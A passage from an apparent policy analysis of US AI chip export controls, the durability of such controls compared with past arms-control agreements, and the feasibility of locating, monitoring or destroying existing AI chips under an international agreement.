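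The Affiliates Rule applied the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, to close a loophole that both smugglers and blacklisted companies could use. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains that BIS suspended the rule after trade negotiations with China. A control that a government can offer in trade talks may end for reasons unrelated to AI.

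### Selling the H200

The H200 decision mattered most because it covered much better chips. In *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that opposed the sale, described the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20. The president said companies could sell H200s to China just after federal prosecutors had announced arrests in a case about smuggling them there.

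The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions five weeks later. The bureau had refused such licences by default, and would now judge each application separately. An exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, that the Chinese buyer screens its remote users, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, five times as many chips as a frontier developer typically trains on.

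The policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. An H100 scores about 16,000, so it also qualifies, although the original restrictions of October 2022 were meant to keep it out of China. The government has never stopped restricting Nvidia's best chips, but it has raised the performance level at which the restrictions begin.

China took fewer chips than the policy allowed. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the H200. By late November 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling the chip there. The release did less damage to American control than it could have, mainly because Beijing wanted China to depend less on Nvidia.

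### Tightening again

The November 2026 rule instead tightened export controls. It requires licences for AI chips bound for Brazil and for four countries that Chinese companies had used as a route to Nvidia's hardware: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

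The same document formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a policy of the previous administration that the current one publicly rejected. But it kept one of the rule's most far-reaching parts, which gives the United States authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going.

Nvidia introduced a tracking requirement for some foreign cloud companies on 30 November. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer and endorsed legislation to support the new rule on rented computing power. Nvidia could withdraw the tracking requirement at any time, because no law yet requires it to track chips.

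### Decisions by a few people

Only the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule followed soon after a change of president. The Trump administration imposed the H20 ban and the Affiliates Rule and then undid both. It also loosened controls on China in January 2026 and tightened them that November. Anyone who estimated political risk by counting elections would have missed most of these reversals.

Export law lets BIS change its rules quickly. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before the rule takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from these requirements. BIS used the exemption to loosen the rules in January 2026 and to tighten them in November, when it invited comments only after the rule was in force, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes.

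BIS can also require a licence for a particular export without publishing anything, by sending one company an "is-informed" letter. In June 2026 it used such a letter to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline three days after releasing it. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, said the government needed a published framework with some durability. He admitted that his own administration had also annoyed businesses by repeatedly revising its rules.

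The officials involved do not always agree. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split within the government. If one department can overrule another, a reshuffle or a lost argument could reverse the decision.

Companies lobby to influence these policies. In 2025 the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Nvidia led a campaign against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill. The president announced the H200 sales in the same month. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The Democratic congressman Gregory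 Meeks has also drawn attention to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval. The timing alone does not show that the gift influenced the decision.

The weakest controls are those a president creates by executive order. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report plans for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) had treated the order as one of two leading examples of regulation based on computing power. The other was the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is part of a law, so no incoming leader can cancel it alone.

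### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress was close to moving some of this power from the president into statute. The immediate cause was allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In late October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company under investigation, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Huang has acknowledged an affair but says he never believed she was a spy, and Beijing denies that she is one. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

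Congress had been considering chip bills for months, and the reports increased support for them. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was forming to limit chip exports to China, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that evening that a proposed amendment to the Senate's defence bill already included a ban on exporting certain very powerful chips.

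| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips | Leaders have approved it for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track their chips and report suspected diversion | Leaders have approved it for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China | Leaders have approved it for the defence bill |
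| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented computing power | Pending, and not among the three approved |

None of these bills is law yet. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and that the three approved bills have survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wants its military funding. Trump's signature is not quite certain, since he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode that veto within ten days.

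Lawmakers have another reason to hurry, because any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, so Republicans who want to set the terms of the legislation have to do it before then.

Without the Remote Access Security Act, the November rule is easier to challenge in court or reverse. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A data-centre company could use that history to argue in court that BIS has exceeded its powers. The case would still be difficult, because the 2018 law exempts BIS from the usual provisions for judicial review. A later administration that disliked the rule could return to the earlier advice without going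 to court.

The AI Overwatch Act may also be weaker than it sounds. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* compares it to the procedure for arms sales, under which Congress can pass a resolution to block a sale but the president can veto it. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. If the chip procedure works the same way, a president could allow a sale with the support of only a third of one chamber. In the next Congress, the Democrats would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto, even if they all voted together.

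Even so, under the procedure a president would have to announce and defend a sale before any chips shipped. A private letter would no longer be enough, and lobbyists would have to persuade more people.

### How four arms-control agreements ended

Four nuclear agreements ended or broke down after 2000, even though leaving an international agreement means breaking with another government. That barrier can make such agreements look sturdier than export rules.

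| Agreement | Who left | Notice | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in force from 1972 | United States, 2002 | Six months | Limits on offensive missiles under START |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from 1988 | United States, 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating; Russia also suspended it | Six months | The 2,692 missiles already destroyed stayed destroyed; New START |
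| Iran nuclear deal, carried out from January 2016 | United States, May 2018 | None, though sanctions returned in stages over 180 days | Iran, five other powers and the inspectors carried on |
| New START, in force from 2011 | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 | None for the suspension | Russia promised to respect the numerical limits until expiry, without inspections |

The two older treaties lasted about 30 years each, far longer than American support for the Iran deal. This may be partly because the Senate had approved both treaties, while President Obama made the Iran deal as a political commitment without asking for Senate approval. But Senate approval did not stop President George W. Bush from leaving the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had accepted by 88 votes to 2. He left it without a vote, and when 32 members of the House sued, a judge dismissed the case.

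Of the four agreements, only the Iran deal fits the pattern of a new leader cancelling an opponent's policy. Republican presidents signed the ABM and INF treaties, and later Republican presidents withdrew from them. Vladimir Putin suspended New START two years after agreeing to extend it.

Six months' notice was useful for missiles because they take years to build. The United States put its first interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004, two years after leaving the ABM Treaty. It moved faster when the INF Treaty ended, testing a formerly banned missile 16 days later, because it had prepared during the notice period. A state leaving a chip agreement could move even faster, because its chips would already be installed. If it could unlock them, it could start a forbidden training run on the day its obligations ended.

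The INF Treaty had the most lasting effect, because the two sides had destroyed their missiles and would have had to build new ones. More of the Iran deal survived than its critics predicted. Iran stayed within the limits on enriched uranium for about a year after the United States withdrew, because it hoped the other members could protect its trade. An agreement with several members may therefore survive the exit of one, at least for a while, but a chip agreement would have trouble surviving the exit of the United States or China.

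These four cases were selected because they ended, so they cannot show how often agreements fail. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has nearly 190 members, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. However, most members never had nuclear weapons, so they gave up less by staying in than the leading AI powers would give up under a limit on AI.

### What makes a control harder to drop

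The executive branch can repeal a regulation on its own, but repealing a statute usually takes the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30 per cent chance of favouring repeal during any two-year Congress. Over ten years, the chance that the president will at some point favour repealing a regulation is 83 per cent. If the three decide independently, the chance that they will all favour repealing a statute in the same Congress is only about 13 per cent. The true figure would be higher because one party often wins all three, though the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement lowers it.

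Statutes also survive through neglect. In 1974 Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union to press it to let Jews and others emigrate. The restriction applied to Russia until 2012, 21 years after the Soviet Union dissolved, because few politicians wanted to put effort into repealing it.

Such durability is a drawback when the technology changes quickly. If Congress had written the performance limits of 2022 into law, it would have needed a new law for each generation of chips. Leaving the numbers to BIS avoids this problem but lets an administration loosen the control by changing them, as the H200 policy did.

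A president may also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept extending that order until a sale closed a year later. The Chip Security Act could also go unenforced for lack of staff. The Business Times reports that members of both parties consider BIS short of experts, so the agency might not have time to read the location reports the act produces.

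In its defence act for 2024, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without either a new law or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Negotiators could ask for a similar clause before signing a chip agreement. No president has yet tested the NATO clause, and courts have been reluctant to settle disputes over treaty withdrawal.

Firms can come to support a control once they have paid to comply with it. Nvidia fought export restrictions for years, but it now has tracking software and compliance staff, and publicly supports some legislation. If the law also required tracking from AMD, its main American rival, tracking would put Nvidia at less of a disadvantage, which would give it a reason to defend the requirement. But Nvidia would also gain from renewed sales to China, where it told investors in 2026 to expect no revenue from AI data centres. If Washington reopened that market to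 Nvidia, the profits would probably matter more to the company than what it had spent on compliance. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, still argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market.

Foreign governments are a less reliable source of support, partly because of the reversals themselves. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that allies need a stable American position to follow, and that without one they are encouraged to build AI infrastructure they control themselves. If they succeed, the United States will have less power over supply even after it settles on a consistent policy.

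International institutions, once established, may keep governments to their commitments, but they take a long time to build. Bernabei and colleagues count 11 years from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material in 1946 until the IAEA's statute came into force. That is nearly three US presidential terms, and at the same pace a treaty first proposed today would take effect in 2037.

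The best precedent for durable technology controls is CoCom, an informal committee with no treaty behind it. The United States and its allies used it from 1949 to 1994 to coordinate restrictions on exports to communist countries. It grew to 17 members and lasted through ten American presidencies and many changes of government in Europe. Members argued about which goods to restrict, and companies sometimes cheated, but no member with advanced industry abandoned the system. A common enemy helped hold CoCom together, and its members dissolved it soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Fear of China could similarly help sustain American chip controls, but not an agreement that included China.

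### The record that would settle it

A good test of a control's durability is whether officials keep refusing licences, inspecting sites and imposing fines after power passes to leaders who had criticised it. The test is harder, and more informative, if those leaders want to make a particular sale and the law stops them. Surviving an election is not enough, because a rule can stay in the regulations unenforced, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for almost two years.

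The ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China meets part of this standard. It has lasted more than four years and continued when Trump replaced Biden. But both presidents supported some version of it, and Trump was able to exempt the H200. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, the first real evidence will come when a president proposes a large sale, Congress rejects it and the chips are not sold. The next president takes office in January 2029.

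An international agreement would have to last much longer. A deal signed in 2027 and meant to last until 2040, as in Plan A, would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. If each election had a 20 per cent chance of producing a president who withdrew from the deal, it would have a 51 per cent chance of surviving all three. Even without counting other threats, this is close to the even odds that the AI Futures Project gives for ten years. China has had the same leader since 2012, so there is no recent change of leadership there to learn from.

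Even surviving three transfers of power would be little evidence that a control will last. A control with a 63 per cent chance of failing at each transfer would still survive three in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take 29 transfers without a failure, which is more than a century of American presidential elections. If 17 governments, as many as CoCom had, adopted the same chip controls and each changed hands every eight years, together they would reach 29 transfers in about 14 years. Those transfers would be weaker evidence if the smaller countries were following the United States.

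## Whether existing chips can be found and destroyed

The harm from a lapse in control depends on how many AI chips are beyond the controller's reach when it happens. If an agreement collapses or a government stops enforcing its rules, the surviving chips can return to unrestricted use. Chips with off-switches would still need a licence or a stolen key to run, but nearly all AI chips today are legacy chips without off-switches. To keep these chips away from a future rule-breaker, a controller would have to find them and then guard or destroy them.

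### How many chips there are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the institute's figures, the total grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the world would have nearly 50 million H100-equivalents in December 2026.

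Most of this stock would be easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10 per cent in China. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a site with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents is very hard to hide. The 29 per cent of the stock that those five companies did not own would be harder to find. If that share has not changed, it now amounts to about 14 million H100-equivalents, spread among smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms, universities, governments and others.

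A controller cannot count on old chips to wear out quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifespan is disputed. It does not subtract retired chips from its total, because sales have grown so fast that chips shipped in the last two years make up most of it anyway.

Public data on chip failure rates is scarce. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced nearly 60 per cent of them to the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had permanently ruined a chip, the annual failure rate would have been about 10 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, since technicians can fix some faults with a restart. Even at 10 per cent a year, 59 per cent of a hidden stockpile would work after five years, and chips that stayed switched off might last longer.

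### Chips that smugglers have already moved

The United States has already lost track of many export-controlled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. They then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, and got a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's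 grey market by their likely sales and got 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses. For example, the share of diversion that comes to light could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

Chips can go missing from the records. Megaspeed, for example, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have reached China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

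Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Super Micro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Purchase records show far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutions that had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips within about six months.

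Smuggled chips are not declared to the US government, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are, because selling them is not illegal in China and Chinese companies use them for ordinary business. If China joined an agreement and wanted to comply, its police could probably find most of them by questioning the dealers. If it wanted to cheat, it would start with hundreds of thousands of chips that are not listed as being in China in any American sales record.

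### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have a plan for rounding up existing chips in their draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website. Each country would bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor the chips or confirm that they were off. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into bigger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

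The drafters think destroying the chips is the only feasible alternative at present to gathering them together. Monitoring scattered chips securely would require better on-chip controls, which the drafters expect will take another two to five years to develop. Gathering the chips would also make them easier to destroy later if a country kept violating the treaty.

The limit of 16 follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in fast, low-precision 8-bit arithmetic would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The limit would affect few hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025.

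The table shows how easily the drafters think governments could find clusters of different sizes, and how long each cluster would take to reach the banned level under the same assumptions about speed.

| Size of hidden cluster | Can governments find it? | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
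| 100 | Perhaps with difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | With more difficulty still | 2 years |

The ban is weakest against the mid-sized clusters in the table. A cluster of 1,000 chips might escape notice, yet it could break the ban in under two weeks. In about seven weeks it could perform the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. That is far below today's frontier, so a few such clusters would not immediately defeat the treaty's purpose, but they would matter more as training methods improved.

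To find the smaller clusters, governments would require owners to report them, trace sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send the police after suspected smugglers, with international inspectors overseeing the work. Deadlines could also depend on size, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared within 10 days and those above 10,000 within another 30. This would help intelligence agencies keep up with checking the declarations, but it would also give a dishonest state more time to hide its smaller sites.

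Police powers can help a government find chips that a company is hiding, but they don't help when the government itself is hiding them. For that case the draft relies on intelligence agencies and on challenge inspections, in which one state demands access to a suspicious site in another. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, warn that states have tended not to demand such inspections when a great power backs the suspected state. They propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically. That could work for a declared data centre that sends out monitoring data, but a secret one would send none, so inspectors would have to look for indirect signs such as its electricity use.

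### What a hidden half per cent could do

Even a well-run search would miss some chips. The median estimate of a forecaster at the AI Futures Project is that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A colleague thinks the United States could probably hide a similar amount, and puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal at around 20 per cent. That figure includes cases in which the project is only on course to overtake the deal, forcing the other parties to respond. The colleague considers a covert project a smaller danger than the deal itself collapsing or decaying.

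Applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 0.5 per cent is 100,000 chips. An H100 doing useful training work at about 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak performs some 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the hidden chips could perform

100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations according to Epoch AI. The hidden chips could do about 70 per cent as many operations in 100 days.

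| Hidden stock, in H100-equivalents | Where the figure comes from | Operations in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% of the stock at the end of 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.7 times |
| 250,000 | 0.5% of about 50 million now | 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.7 times |
| 660,000 | All the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 4.6 times |

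Grok 4 is no longer a frontier model. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs now use about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and 250,000 hidden chips would need 19 months to match one. The same chips would also be needed for all the other work that a developer's chips do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for research and training. A secret stock of 100,000 would be about the size of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2023.

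A covert project with so little hardware would fall further behind in an open race, but it is dangerous in a slowdown because the supervised developers have agreed to wait. It would also have trouble replacing broken chips. Even if it built the most capable AI, it might need factories, robots or weapons to exploit its lead, and those would be hard to conceal.

The 20 per cent estimate is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's own calculation that a government training secretly on chips that inspectors missed would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two are compatible if the 20 per cent mostly reflects the chance that the central forecast is wrong. For instance, the hidden stock could be several times larger than forecast, or an unexpected discovery could make a small stock sufficient.

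### Destroying chips by agreement

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that the United States and China each destroy an agreed fraction of their chips once AI reaches a certain level of capability. This would be simpler than monitoring, because it is much easier to check that a chip has been destroyed than to check what it is computing. Greenblatt thinks the deal would probably be worse than a well-run comprehensive agreement, which could keep the chips for safety research and ordinary business.

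No government has done this with AI chips, but verification could use existing methods. Each side would declare its chips by serial number, and the other would compare the list with the records of Nvidia, TSMC and the server makers. Inspectors would test that each chip worked before it was destroyed, so that the owner could not substitute a broken chip or a dummy like those in the Super Micro case. They would then watch a machine shred the chip together with its memory, which is scarce enough to be worth salvaging.

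Counting undeclared chips is harder. Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies could estimate each side's total to within 5 per cent, partly because neither side is likely to start hiding chips until late, so normal business records will exist. A commenter replied that two leading estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 50 per cent, and that deep cuts require more certainty than shallow ones. If a country has 100 chips, hides 5 and destroys an agreed share of the other 95, the hidden chips are a small part of what it has left unless the cut is deep, in which case they could be most of it.

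| Share of declared chips destroyed | Chips meant to remain | Chips that actually remain | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 52.5 | 5% |
| 90% | 10 | 14.5 | 45% |
| 99% | 1 | 5.95 | 495% |

Public estimates of China's computing power are not nearly accurate enough for a 90 per cent cut. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, gave nearly the same number. Even so, ChinaTalk considers the result accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Five per cent of the total is 140,000 H100-equivalents, and the uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is more than nine times that. Intelligence agencies may have better estimates than journalists do, but a 90 per cent cut would require much more accurate ones.

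The parties would also have to agree on what counts as half. H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, but the capacity to run AI agents depends more on memory and on the links between chips. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied 50 per cent of the world's computing power in H100-equivalents, but about 73 per cent of its capacity to run agents. A country with the average mix of chips could therefore meet a 50 per cent cut by destroying all its non-Blackwell chips, and lose only about 27 per cent of its capacity to run agents. The 73 per cent figure comes from a theoretical index, and Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved only about half the predicted speed in a test on a real model. Negotiators could avoid the problem by requiring each side to destroy the same fraction of every type of chip.

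Destroying equal fractions might not seem fair either. If both countries destroyed half their chips, the ratio between them would stay the same, and China might not want to make its disadvantage permanent.

### The cost, and how long disarmament takes

Half of today's stock is about 25 million H100-equivalents, which would have cost roughly $450 billion at $18,000 each, including the servers. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts capital spending by the five largest American cloud and internet companies at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the loss would equal about six months of their investment. It also reports that AI companies had annualized revenue of $345 billion in October. It is uncertain how much of that revenue would be lost, because owners would keep their most profitable work on the remaining chips and raise prices.

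A critic of Greenblatt's comparison with nuclear arms reduction pointed out that surplus warheads contribute almost nothing to an economy, while even an old AI chip can do useful civilian work. Destroying chips is therefore more expensive than disarmament usually is. The expense may also make the destruction more convincing, since a government that destroys $100 billion worth of working equipment is unlikely to be faking its disarmament.

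The cut would not last long by itself. The world added about 30 million H100-equivalents over the past year, so factories working at the same pace would replace the lost 25 million in about ten months. The INF Treaty addressed this problem for missiles by also covering production. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A chip agreement would need similar teams at a small number of factories.

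Chemical weapons are a more discouraging precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks, a deadline which could be extended to 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon in July 2023, more than 26 years after the convention took effect. Both countries had to build special plants to neutralise or burn tens of thousands of tonnes of poison, and American communities near the sites fought plans for incinerators.

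Chips are not poisonous the way nerve agents are, and a shredder is much simpler than a nerve-agent incinerator. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) puts the number of AI chips in the world's data centres in 2026 at about 20 million. If a hundred sites could each test and shred 1,000 chips a day, they would destroy half of those chips in 100 days. Removing the chips from working data centres without disrupting hospitals and banks would probably take longer than shredding them, and lawsuits over compensation would probably take even longer.

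Syria is the better warning, because the supervised destruction of its declared chemicals did not establish that it had declared everything. It joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals under international supervision. Investigators from the United Nations and the convention's inspectorate later concluded that it had used sarin, a nerve agent, in April 2017.

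### The dry tinder problem

Plan A would add to the stock of chips rather than destroy it while the deal held. The United States and China would hold back improvements in AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Forethought compares the growing stock to dry tinder piling up inside a city that has stopped a fire at its gates. If the deal failed, AI systems could use the hardware to improve their own software much faster than they could have before the slowdown.

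Its calculation starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power would speed up this process about fivefold. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033, so the process would run about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and a year's progress would take about two weeks. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase, it would run about 600 times as fast, and a year's progress would take less than a day. Developers could also immediately start using a store of published but forbidden algorithms.

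These figures apply one rule of thumb across a 10,000-fold increase in hardware, so the estimate for 2040 in particular is little more than a guess. The claim that a later race would be faster is easier to defend than any estimate of how much faster. How much the added speed matters depends on how dangerous the earlier race would have been. If an uncontrolled race in 2030 would almost certainly have ended in disaster, a faster one later could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept AI from improving itself explosively, the slowdown could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

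Supporters of Plan A have two reasons to build the chips anyway. First, inspectors can guard hardware, whereas better algorithms leak to covert projects. Second, plentiful computing power lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. To limit the danger the new chips would pose if the deal collapses, Plan A calls for destroying them in that event.

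Forethought's greatest doubt is whether governments would go through with destroying the chips. The economic damage would be certain and immediate, while the benefit would depend on a danger that leaders might no longer believe in by then. Governments would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, or new chips would soon replace the old ones. Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to relax export controls that cost it sales in a single country, and companies would lobby far harder against losing most of the physical economy.

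Forethought leans towards starting with the reverse plan, in which governments freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Its best argument is that a government that regrets the freeze can order more chips, although they will take time to arrive, whereas one that regrets building 10,000 times as much computing power has to persuade the owners to give it up. But software advances would help anyone with hidden chips, so freezing hardware would make finding those chips more important.

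### Phones, laptops and gaming computers

Destroying every AI chip would still leave billions of consumer devices. Enough of them together could in principle train a frontier model, but limits on memory and communication make this hard.

A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to hold them if each is stored in one byte. That would fill 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 63 gaming cards with 16 gigabytes each, and training needs several times more memory. The machines must also keep exchanging updates. An H100's direct links to neighbouring chips could carry 1,000 gigabytes in about a second, while a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need 22 hours. Engineers have found ways to compress updates and exchange them less often, which is how volunteers with scattered machines have trained small models.

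Consumer devices are therefore poorly suited to training a frontier model in secret, but they are much better at running existing models. A gaming computer can run a small open-weight model without an internet connection, and a controller that had destroyed all the AI chips would have no practical way to prevent this.

### Models and methods outlast the chips

A model survives the destruction of the chips that trained it if someone has a copy. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If governments destroyed every AI chip tomorrow, people around the world would still have copies of models not far behind the frontier.

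Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training it did. The trillion-parameter model in the example would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, fewer than the 16 that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites. The draft permits this because it is meant to prevent the development of more capable models while letting people keep using existing ones.

Better training methods also make surviving chips more useful. Suppose that each year researchers cut the computing power needed to train a given model to a third of what it was, and 10 per cent of a hidden stockpile breaks down. After three years, a stockpile of 100,000 chips has shrunk to 73,000, but each chip does the work of 27. Together they can do as much training as almost two million chips could at the start. Whether a hidden stockpile's training capacity grows or shrinks therefore depends more on the pace of research than on how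 long the chips last.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient training as well as training itself, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions might keep the hidden chips in the example from improving at anything like a threefold rate. But they would require governments to supervise what scientists study, which is much more intrusive than counting chips, and they would come too late for methods already published.
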